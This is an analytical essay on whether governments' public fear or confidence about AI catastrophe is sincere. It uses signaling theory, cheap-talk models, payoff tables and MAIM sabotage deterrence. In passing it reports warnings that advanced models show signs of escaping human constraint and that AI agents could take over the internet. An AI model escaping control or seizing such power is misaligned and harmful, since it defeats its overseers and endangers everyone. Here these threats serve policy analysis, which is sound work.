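# Professed fear of AI catastrophe as a strategic signal between states

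## What it means for a government to profess fear of AI

A government professes fear of AI when it states publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, whether or not it believes this. Governments have made such statements since 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration that year, recording their concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a paper on whether states might agree to halt work on superintelligence. Rivals have good reason to wonder whether a government believes its own warning, because such warnings usually come with a request that someone, often a competitor, slow down or accept rules.

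Two statements from Beijing in the autumn of 2026 show the difficulty of interpreting a government's professed fear of AI. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking AI developers to slow down. Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, in Xinhua's English wording (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI might even come to threaten human survival.

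An American official could read the two texts in several ways. Perhaps the leadership in Beijing had become frightened over those two months. Perhaps it had been frightened all along, and Guo objected only to Amodei's accompanying call for Washington to keep denying China advanced chips, which ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. The *Qiushi* essay could also be a bargaining position, since Qing Yuan complains of unilateral export controls too, and those are harder to defend to a reader who accepts that AI endangers everyone. Or the two texts may have come from different offices that did not coordinate. An outsider cannot tell from the texts alone which of these readings is right.

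### What a government may be afraid of

"Catastrophe" covers at least four worries. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the wishes of their developers and governments in ways that people cannot stop. Misuse means criminals or terrorists using an obedient system to carry out an attack. Social disorder includes forged recordings, the manipulation of opinion and, most importantly for some governments, political unrest. Rival dominance means another state getting the most powerful AI first and dictating terms. Qing Yuan raises all four in one essay. The examples include faked audio of politicians, criminal attacks on cities' water and power systems, and unnamed countries that break up the world's AI supply chain. Qing Yuan also raises a worry that falls somewhere between these categories, that a military algorithm could misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict.

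These fears call for different policies. A government has a reason to slow its own laboratories if it fears losing control of AI, but to speed them up if it fears falling behind a rival. Beall (2025) testified to the US House of Representatives that the United States was in two races with China: a familiar contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, and an unprecedented race toward artificial superintelligence that gets less attention. A politician who calls AI an existential challenge could have either race in mind.

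Vocabulary makes the confusion worse. English speakers tend to say "safety" when a thing might fail by itself and "security" when they expect an attacker. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, and the Center for AI Policy notes in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that English is unusual in having two. A Chinese *anquan* standard for generative AI, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names more than thirty risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, would appear on any country's list. Others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. The China Media Project argues in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that key parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A ministry that promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may therefore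 be sincere and have censorship in mind.

The slippage between "safety" and "security" occurs in English as well as Chinese. In early 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats the growth of such bodies since 2023 as a sign that the perceived harm of losing control of AI now drives state policy. Their growth doesn't establish this, because a government that worried only about hackers would also want a laboratory to test models, and might well call it an AI security institute.

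### Four cases

Once it is clear which danger a government means, its statement falls into one of four cases, depending on what the government says and privately believes.

| | It says AI could cause a catastrophe | It says AI is under control |
|---|---|---|
| **It is privately afraid** | Sincere fear | Feigned confidence |
| **It is not privately afraid** | Feigned fear | Sincere confidence |

Suspicious rivals usually have feigned fear in mind, where a government that thinks AI is manageable exaggerates the danger so that a competitor will slow down. A government can also feign confidence by claiming that AI is under control, or that its dangers are small, while privately doubting it, perhaps to deter a rival or keep the public calm. Feigned confidence gets less attention than feigned fear. This may be a mistake, because a government that hides its fear probably also hides whatever caused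 it.

A government that dismisses another's real fear of AI as a trick loses a partner against a danger that threatens both countries, but if it believes a false profession of fear, it may slow its own AI development while the other country continues.

Real governments don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Fear comes in degrees, and a cabinet that privately puts the chance of disaster at one in fifty may publish a warning that implies one in two. Officials in the same government also disagree with each other. Some have never thought about the risk and repeat a speechwriter's phrase, which is neither sincere nor quite a lie.

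A warning about AI can be sincere and still benefit the person who gives it, so identifying who benefits doesn't settle whether the fear is real. Amodei's essay is an example. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and he also wanted chip restrictions that would preserve the American lead. ABC News reported that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper could be right about whom the proposals favor and still be wrong about what Amodei believes, because someone who is truly afraid of AI may want their own side to be ahead for that very reason.

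A motive for professing fear weakens the statement as evidence of fear, but does not show that the fear is absent. If a government would have reason to issue the same warning whether or not it was afraid, a rival can learn little from the warning about whether the government is afraid.

People inside AI companies face the same suspicion. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that the industry's fear of its own products "is not a marketing stunt". Someone running a marketing stunt would also deny it, but Coxon's resignation is harder to explain away because it meant giving up a job.

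### Signals that anyone can send and signals that few would

Economists and political scientists study that difference as a problem of signaling. A sender knows something about itself, called its type, that a receiver has to infer from what the sender says and does. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, drawing on military scholars, notes that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was how far the Soviet Union would go, which he could not learn from a count of the missiles on the island. The type in that case was Soviet resolve. For a government that professes fear of AI, the type consists of how afraid it is and how much it wants to lead, and both can be high at once.

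Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds no one and can't be checked. Most speeches about humanity's common future are cheap talk. It can still inform a listener whose interests are close enough to the speaker's, but rivals' interests often are not. A costly signal is an act that informs others because a different kind of sender would not find it worth doing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, gives the textbook example of a state that mobilizes troops in a crisis. Mobilization is expensive, so a state that cares little about the outcome usually won't do it.

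A government can show that it fears AI catastrophe by making a sacrifice it would refuse to make if it were unafraid. Hosting an expensive summit on AI risk is not enough, because a rich government could do that for the prestige whether or not it was afraid.

Suppose there are two governments, one afraid of AI and one that only wants its competitor to slow down. If both publish editorials warning about AI, the two types pool, meaning that they send the same signal and other countries can't tell which government is afraid. Now suppose that other countries listen only to a government that has first halted its own most advanced project. The frightened government might be willing to do that. The other government would be giving up the lead it was trying to win, so it keeps quiet. The types have now separated, meaning that they send different signals and other countries can tell them apart. Pooling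 does the most harm to the frightened government, because it can't convince its rival that its fear is real.

Even a signal that distinguishes one type of state from another can become outdated. Patell and Guest point out that the formal models hold a state's type fixed, while in practice new officials take office and current ones change their aims. They worry that an America restrained today might turn aggressive once it held overwhelming power, and that an aggressive state could feign restraint until then. The same problem applies to fear, because one administration's sincere alarm is weak evidence about the next administration.

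The political scientist Robert Jervis had made a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which applied the sociologist Erving Goffman's ideas about self-presentation to bargaining between states. Jervis used "signal" more narrowly than economists do, to mean a statement or gesture that announces a state's intentions and that a deceiver can produce as easily as an honest state. An index is evidence that observers believe because the sender would find it hard to manipulate. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes an index as too costly to fake or too integral to what the actor is, and treats signals and indices as forerunners of "cheap talk" and "costly signals".

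Costly signals match Jervis's indices a little loosely, because a state sends a costly signal on purpose, whereas an index can be something it would rather keep private, such as its orders to its own laboratories. An editorial about the dangers of AI is a signal in Jervis's sense. The share of a national laboratory's computing power that goes to safety research is closer to an index, at least until the government learns that foreigners are watching that number and starts adjusting it for show. Jervis also found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, and that they overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm its actions cause. A government that is sure the other side is scheming can therefore dismiss even good evidence of fear.

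CSET applied this theory to AI early, in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. That definition fits public promises best, and it is narrower than CSET's own list of mechanisms, which includes costs the sender bears whatever happens afterwards. The report has three case studies: military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights and privacy, and companies' decisions about releasing large language models. None is about whether a government that professes fear of AI is sincere.

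Some of CSET's findings still apply to professed fear of AI. CSET warned that American talk of democratic AI could expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy and strain relations with partners who do not share democratic values, so a government's statements may harm it more than it expected. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may judge the drawbacks of signaling differently from governments.

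### Who speaks for a state

A receiver also has to decide whose statements to treat as signals. Godwin and Miller's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* describes a calibrated hierarchy of official protests, authoritative press comment and leaders' statements through which Beijing warns that it may use force. Warnings about AI may not follow the same hierarchy, but the people who give them also differ in how far their words commit the state.

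Statements by leaders commit a government most. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that one of China's seven highest officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025 against unrestrained competition in AI. Everyone would notice a retreat from a statement like that. Statements by ministries also bind the state, though each ministry tends to speak about its own work. Guo was answering a question at a regular press briefing. The head of the Ministry of State Security, who has called for a faster build-up of a system to manage AI security risks, has concerns other than diplomacy.

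Statements in party journals are harder to rank. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The warning was at least deliberate, since Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") repeated it on the journal's website eleven days later.

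Advisers' statements commit the state to less than its leaders' statements do, but advisers often know more about AI. Prominent figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025, include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; the computer scientist Andrew Yao; and Xue Lan, whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In September 2025 the country's most influential AI standards body issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the framework as showing how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI's risks. The top leadership may understand them differently.

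Scientists' warnings about AI don't commit the state to anything, but they can still be good evidence of what officials are hearing. In July 2026, Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there that the risk of AI replacing humanity and driving it extinct has always existed (Guancha, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). Most of the warnings in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* come from Chinese-language platforms, many of them from talks to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. These warnings are therefore unlikely to have been meant to trick Americans into slowing down.

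Fears voiced by companies are the hardest case. The call that Guo dismissed came from a chief executive, and the US government did not endorse it. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump played down calls to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. Foreign observers may not distinguish the company from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program became superhuman at the board game Go, treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst in Beijing who makes the same assumption could mistake Amodei's fear for the US government's, or could compare it with Trump's confidence and conclude that one of the two men is lying.

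## What a government gains by professing fear or confidence

The first step in judging a government's professed fear or confidence about AI is to ask what the government gains if others believe it. A motive doesn't prove insincerity, but it suggests what to watch for afterwards. For example, a government that wanted chips may lose interest in safety once it has them.

### What professed fear can win

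A government that trails in AI gains time if the leader becomes afraid and slows down. Some Americans accuse China of trying to bring this about. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation, Doug Kelly, head of the advocacy group American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was pushing Americans to stop building data centers. Kelly also has a motive for making this accusation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which recounts the episode, reports that Meta funds his group and that he opposes a patchwork of state AI laws on the ground that it would help China.

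Professing fear could also help China seek relief from chip controls. The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and China can argue that countries facing a common danger should not embargo one another. In an interview that *Newsweek* published on 30 September 2026, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, called for both countries to install "guardrails and brakes" and urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping had similarly combined the two ideas in Shanghai in July, when he called for AI governance to be a global effort and objected to the "overstretching" of national security, as Fortune (2026) reported.

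Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by the Associated Press, said Beijing faces the question of what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power. A government that only wanted chips would ask this, but so would one that feared AI catastrophe and might hesitate to slow down if that left it permanently behind.

Americans can use fear to justify controls on chip exports to China. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip policy partly to a belief about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. They feared a rival's success, which gave them a reason to deny China chips but not to slow American laboratories.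 Many of them probably believed this, but the belief was also useful. Samm Sacks of New America, a research organization, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

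Governments also compete to write the world's rules for AI, and fear of the technology makes rules seem necessary. Xi said in Shanghai that no single nation should dominate AI, and has called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Either government can believe in the danger and still care mostly about who writes the rules.

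Some warnings have a domestic purpose. In a September 2026 essay, China's minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A ministry that polices dissent gains authority from such a warning, however foreigners interpret it. An American analyst who assumes the essay was a message to Washington may wrongly suspect an attempt to deceive the United States.

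A government could also profess fear to hide that it had given in to a threat. Delaney gives an example in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of arguments about sabotaging AI projects. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If China threatened to attack American AI projects and the United States backed down, Delaney suggests, Washington could say it was holding back because of its own safety worries.

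### Why every government wants its rival to slow down

Rivals worry most that a warning is a ploy to slow them down, and a payoff table shows why such a ploy is hard to detect. Two states each choose whether to race toward the most powerful AI or to slow down. V is the value of leading, and p is the chance of catastrophe if both race, as estimated by the state giving the warning (the sender). The sender loses 1000 if a catastrophe happens. If only one state slows, the chance of catastrophe falls by just a tenth, because the other is still racing. If both slow, it falls to zero.

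The sender expects 0.5V from an even race, 0.9V if only its rival slows, and 0.1V if only the sender slows. If both slow, it gets 0.3V because both delay some of the benefits. The last two columns set V at 100.

| | Sender's payoff | Fearful state (p = 0.2) | Unafraid state (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.5V − 1000p | −150 | 40 |
| Only the rival slows | 0.9V − 900p | −90 | 81 |
| Only the sender slows | 0.1V − 900p | −170 | 1 |
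| Both slow | 0.3V | 30 | 30 |

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the value of leading in AI and the harm from a catastrophe in the same units. The argument depends more on how each state ranks the outcomes than on the exact numbers.

A racing government gains 0.4V + 100p when its rival slows down. The fearful state gains 60, moving from −150 to −90, and the unafraid state gains 41, moving from 40 to 81. The gain is positive whatever p is, so both states want their rival to slow down and have a reason to call AI dangerous. A state's statement that AI is dangerous is therefore weak evidence that it is afraid.

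The fearful state much prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race (30 against −150), while the unafraid state would rather race (40 against 30). In general, a state prefers a joint slowdown if 0.3V is greater than 0.5V − 1000p, which means that p must exceed 0.0002V. This threshold rises with V, the value a government places on leading. With V at 100 it is 2%, so a government may want a joint slowdown even if it thinks disaster is unlikely. With V at 1000 it is 20%, and the fearful state in the table would be indifferent between slowing and racing.

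A government that keeps racing may still be afraid, as the table shows. If the rival races, the fearful state gets −150 by racing and −170 by slowing alone, so it races too. It would slow alone only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 40%. If the rival slowed, the fearful state would get 30 by slowing and −90 by racing, so it would slow as well. The unafraid state would keep racing in that case and get 81.

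A mildly fearful state would sincerely propose a joint slowdown but could then gain by breaking it. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it gets nothing from a joint race, 30 from a joint slowdown, and 45 from racing on after its rival has slowed. With V at 100, any state whose estimate lies between 2% and about 7% has these incentives. A rival would be unwise to rely on such a state's promise, even though its fear is real.

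Published models support parts of this picture and contradict others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think others will. Two fearful states in the table would face that dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* fixes the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and varies how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, both may prefer a mutual pause, though each still fears that the other will exploit the pause. If they think it would be less bad, the only stable outcome is a race, even when both expect the race to end in ruin.

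*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, racing can remain the only rational strategy despite existential risk, because the catastrophe would strike everyone while the prize goes almost entirely to the winner. The payoff table gives a similar result if V rises to 1000, since even a state that puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The models differ mainly in the size of the prize relative to the disaster, and a government that professes fear rarely says how large it thinks the prize is.

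### What professed confidence can win

A government may also gain by sounding confident, for example by discouraging a rival from racing. In September 2026 President Trump, asked about slowing the industry, said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A rival that believes it can't catch up might spend its money elsewhere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives this some support, since in its model the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly level.

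However, a government whose boasts convince a rival that it has lost the race to superintelligence may provoke an attack instead of a surrender. Katzke and Futerman argue that an adversary has more reason to attack the leader's project if it expects to lose than if it thinks it can still win.

Persuading a rival that one is unafraid does not necessarily help either. In the payoff table, an unafraid state races whatever the other side does. A rival that believes it faces such a state will therefore expect a race, and will race too unless its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe exceeds 40%. Feigned confidence can prevent a joint slowdown that both governments, privately afraid, would have preferred.

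Investors and allies are more receptive to professed confidence. AI stocks plunged on 14 September after the calls for a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. A government whose economy depends on AI spending has good reason to calm the markets. Trump had likened the technology's critics to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that would not happen, and he may well have believed it.

Foreign ministries are also less likely to build on a country's AI if its own government says the technology could escape control. This matters to the United States, which Transformer describes as trying to spread its hardware, software and standards as widely as possible. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The same concern applies to China, whose companies sell cheaper models abroad.

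### Hiding fear to avoid sabotage

A government has the strongest reason to feign confidence if its rivals are prepared to attack an AI project that frightens them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that great powers are already heading for this situation, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival racing toward superintelligence would disable the rival's project, starting with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bombing data centers as a last resort. Because each side expects this, neither rushes to build superintelligence.

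This scheme depends on what the rival believes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that states would disrupt a project whenever they perceived it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. Patell and Guest likewise argue that a merely perceived threat could provoke preventive action, even if the feared capability turned out to be impossible.

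Suppose a rival expects to lose 1000 if a foreign AI project escapes control, and 100 if it sabotages the project, which would certainly work. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of escape is above 10%, because it then expects to lose more than 100 by waiting. Now suppose the developer's government privately puts the chance at 20%. If the government says so and the rival believes it, the rival expects to lose 200 by waiting and attacks. If the government persuades the rival that the chance is 1%, the rival expects to lose only 10 by waiting and leaves the project alone.

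A frightened government could avoid the attack by stopping, so the government with an incentive to lie is one that is frightened but intends to continue. The payoff table shows that such governments may be common, because a fearful state that expects its rival to race will race too. The potential attacker has the opposite incentive, to profess fear of the developer's project, because seeming terrified makes its threat of sabotage more believable and gives it a better excuse for sabotage.

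Concealing fear removes only one reason for attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival is in danger if the developer loses control of a superintelligence, but also if the developer keeps control, because the developer could then dominate everyone else. Suppose the rival expects to lose 150 if the developer keeps control. Even if the developer persuades it that the chance of losing control is only 1%, the rival's expected loss from waiting is still about 158, well above the 100 it would lose by sabotaging the project. To remove both reasons for attack, the developer would have to persuade its rival that the AI was safe and that it was not powerful enough to let the developer dominate.

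Critics doubt that the scheme would work, and some of their doubts affect how much a government gains by lying. The most important is that an attack might start a war. If fear of escalation raises the cost of sabotage from 100 to 300, the rival strikes only when it puts the chance of catastrophe above 30%, and the government with a private estimate of 20% can admit it without being attacked. If escalation is set aside but sabotage works only half the time, the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that developers could harden their projects against covert methods until only missile strikes remained as a threat. A developer with that much protection would have less reason to hide its fears, though the standoff would be more dangerous.

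An unclear threshold for attack also strengthens a developer's incentive to lie. Delaney notes that no clear line separates a tolerable AI project from an intolerable one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguity can deter, as it does with cyberattacks on power grids. That may be right, but a developer that doesn't know whether its rival would strike at a 5% or a 30% risk of catastrophe has reason to admit to as little danger as possible. Better inspection would weaken this incentive. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to verify what happens in each other's data centers, and a rival that could do this would rely less on the developer's assurances.

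The incentive also depends on whether governments take the threat of sabotage seriously. Delaney puts the chance at 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, at 60% that it would then mount attacks serious enough to cause at least six months' delay, and at 60% that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and multiplied together they give about a 25% chance that the dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. Even a government that thought an attack unlikely could have reason to tell its spokespeople to avoid the word "uncontrollable".

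### Mao, Khrushchev and the bomb

Governments have feigned confidence about catastrophe before. In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Mao Zedong told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger" with which American reactionaries tried to scare people. In November 1957 he told communist leaders in Moscow that, at worst, a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist.

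Mao acted more cautiously than he spoke. In January 1955, the Chinese leadership decided to build its own bomb. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, connects that decision to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis. During the second crisis, in 1958, Mao ordered Chinese gunners not to fire on American ships. Historians generally see the "paper tiger" line as an attempt by a country without nuclear weapons to make nuclear threats against it useless. They are less sure how much of the Moscow speech was bluff. Mao seems to have believed that China's size and population would let it survive a war that would destroy smaller countries.

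Nikita Khrushchev bluffed about Soviet strength. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Over the next four years Khrushchev talked as if such missiles were in mass production, though the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. He said they came off the line like sausages, and in November 1959 he said a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei later recalled that when he asked his father how he could say such things, Khrushchev answered that what mattered was for the Americans to believe them.

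*Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, draws on records that show Khrushchev hoped bluster would make up for military weakness. Some of the bluster was grounded in fact, since the rocket worked and shorter-range Soviet missiles did threaten Western Europe. His public ease about nuclear war was less genuine. He recalled that he could not sleep for several days after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons, in 1953. Yet when Georgy Malenkov, then the Soviet premier, said in 1954 that a new world war would destroy civilization, Khrushchev and other colleagues made him retract the statement because they thought admitting such a fear showed weakness.

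The Soviet Union's false missile claims backfired. They helped convince Americans that the United States had fallen behind, John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the "missile gap" in 1960, and the United States built more missiles. Satellite photographs then exposed the bluff, and in September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental launchers to between 10 and 25. A false claim about AI might last longer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Satellite photographs of a data center also won't show whether the engineers inside trust the system they are training.

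Mao played down an enemy's weapon, and Khrushchev exaggerated his own. A government that feigns confidence about AI differs from both because it may be hiding a danger posed by its own AI systems, which could harm the rival it is trying to impress.

### "Our AI is safe, theirs is dangerous"

A government can get the benefits of professing both fear and confidence by describing a rival's AI as dangerous and its own as responsible. If others believe this, the rival comes under pressure to slow down and controls on it look reasonable, while the government's own investors stay calm and nobody has an excuse to sabotage its laboratories.

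According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defense ministry, warned that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could come true. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. In the United States, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, according to Transformer. Andreessen does not speak for the government, but two former employees of his circle's firms and several of the circle's allies have advised the White House on technology.

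A government that makes such a statement is asking for the outcome in the payoff table in which only the rival slows. This is the best outcome for an unafraid state, at 81, but it is worth −90 to a fearful state, which would get 30 if both slowed. A government that fears losing control of AI therefore has a strong reason to include its own laboratories in the warning. Leaving them out is some evidence that a government fears something else, such as the rival's power, but it isn't conclusive, because the government might sincerely believe that its own engineers are more careful.

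Listeners in a rival state may pay more attention to what a speaker asks for than to what he says he believes. In September 2026 Amodei wanted American companies to slow down, while Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts consulted by the *Global Times* considered the disagreement superficial. They thought both men wanted to contain China and keep the United States ahead.

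## When words alone can carry information

A government's statement can still inform other states when the government has a motive to make them afraid or confident. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) gives the example of a firm that must assign a new employee, Sally, to a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally will be happier in the job that suits her ability, she will describe her ability honestly and the firm can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, the firm learns nothing from her claim that she is capable. Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

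### How exaggeration makes messages vague

Rival governments usually want some of the same things and disagree about others. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzed this situation with what became the standard model of cheap talk. In the model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

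In the simplest version, the fact is a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Here θ is how dangerous AI is, and the receiver chooses y, how far to slow its own AI projects. The receiver wants y to equal θ and loses (y − θ)². The sender wants y to equal θ + b and loses (y − θ − b)². The bias b is how much further the sender wants the receiver to slow than the receiver would choose if it knew θ.

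The sender can't report θ exactly and expect the receiver to believe it. If the receiver believed the report, the sender would add b to it. If the receiver subtracted b to correct for this, the sender would add 2b. Farrell and Rabin explain that this rules out only precise communication. If the receiver responds to just a few broad messages, the smallest available lie may exaggerate more than the sender wants.

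Suppose b is 0.1 and the sender can say either "low danger" or "high danger". It says "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when θ is above 0.3. A receiver that hears "low" knows θ is between 0 and 0.3, so it chooses the average, 0.15. If it hears "high", it chooses 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers to say "low" when θ is lower and "high" when θ is higher. The sender therefore never gains by lying, and the receiver learns which range θ is in but not its exact value.

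Now suppose b is 0.3. If the receiver expects the sender to switch from "low" to "high" at 0.2, it responds to "low" with 0.1 and to "high" with 0.6. But a sender that sees a θ of 0.2 wants 0.5, which is much closer to 0.6, so it says "high". The same happens at every other dividing line. The receiver therefore ignores the message and chooses 0.5, as it would have if the sender had stayed silent, an outcome economists call babbling.

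N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias. Two messages require a bias below 1/4, and three require a bias below 1/12. With a bias of 0.02, the sender could use up to five. In a corrigendum to the 1982 paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist but confirmed the theorem.

Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) showed in *Straight Talk* that repeated exchanges can achieve a better outcome than any single statement when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35. So two governments with a bias of 0.3, which could learn nothing from a single announcement, might still learn something from extended talks.

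In the model, both sides know the bias. Real governments have to guess it, and one that overestimates how much its rival wants it to slow down will ignore informative warnings. Babbling is possible even when interests agree perfectly, because a sender has no reason to choose its words carefully if nobody listens. Farrell and Rabin think this is unlikely among people who share a language, since listeners normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Governments that have distrusted each other for decades may not start from what the words mean.

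### Pleas and offers

In the payoff table, the fearful state and the unafraid state both gain if the rival slows down (60 and 41), so both plead for it to do so. The plea is therefore babbling. Sally is in the same position when the demanding job pays better.

An offer to slow down together, with inspectors checking both sides, can distinguish a fearful state from an unafraid one. The fearful state prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race (a payoff of 30 against −150), so it is glad to make the offer, while the unafraid state would rather race (40 against 30). The offer is as easy to state as the plea, but it isn't strictly cheap talk, because inspection binds the sender once the rival agrees and the deal begins.

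The offer still shows only that the sender puts the chance of catastrophe above the 2% threshold. A government that puts it at 3% would make the same offer as one that puts it at 30%. A refusal is ambiguous too, because a government that seriously fears catastrophe may still prefer a joint race if it values leading highly enough.

For an offer of a verified slowdown to be evidence of fear, there must also be a real chance that the rival will accept it. An unafraid state loses 10 points if the rival accepts. If it puts the chance of that at only 5%, its expected loss is half a point, and good publicity could easily be worth more. A government can therefore feign fear by offering a slowdown on conditions it knows its rival will reject.

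If nobody can verify the deal, an unafraid state accepts it, races on while its rival slows, and gets 81, so agreeing to the deal is not evidence of fear. A sufficiently frightened receiver might still be wise to take the risk, because the more it fears AI, the less it needs to trust the sender before slowing down. Suppose the receiver puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. If it slows, it gets 30 when the sender keeps its word and −170 when the sender cheats. If it races, it gets −90 against an honest sender and −150 against a cheat. Slowing is better on average if the chance that the sender is honest exceeds one in seven. If the receiver instead puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, slowing is better only if the sender is more likely to be honest than not.

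### A warning is also evidence about AI

Most theories of signaling between states concern facts about the sender, such as how hard it would fight for an island. Learning that a rival would fight hard gives a government no reason to value the island more. Fear of AI is different because it is partly a belief about the world. A government that believes its rival is afraid may also conclude that AI is dangerous.

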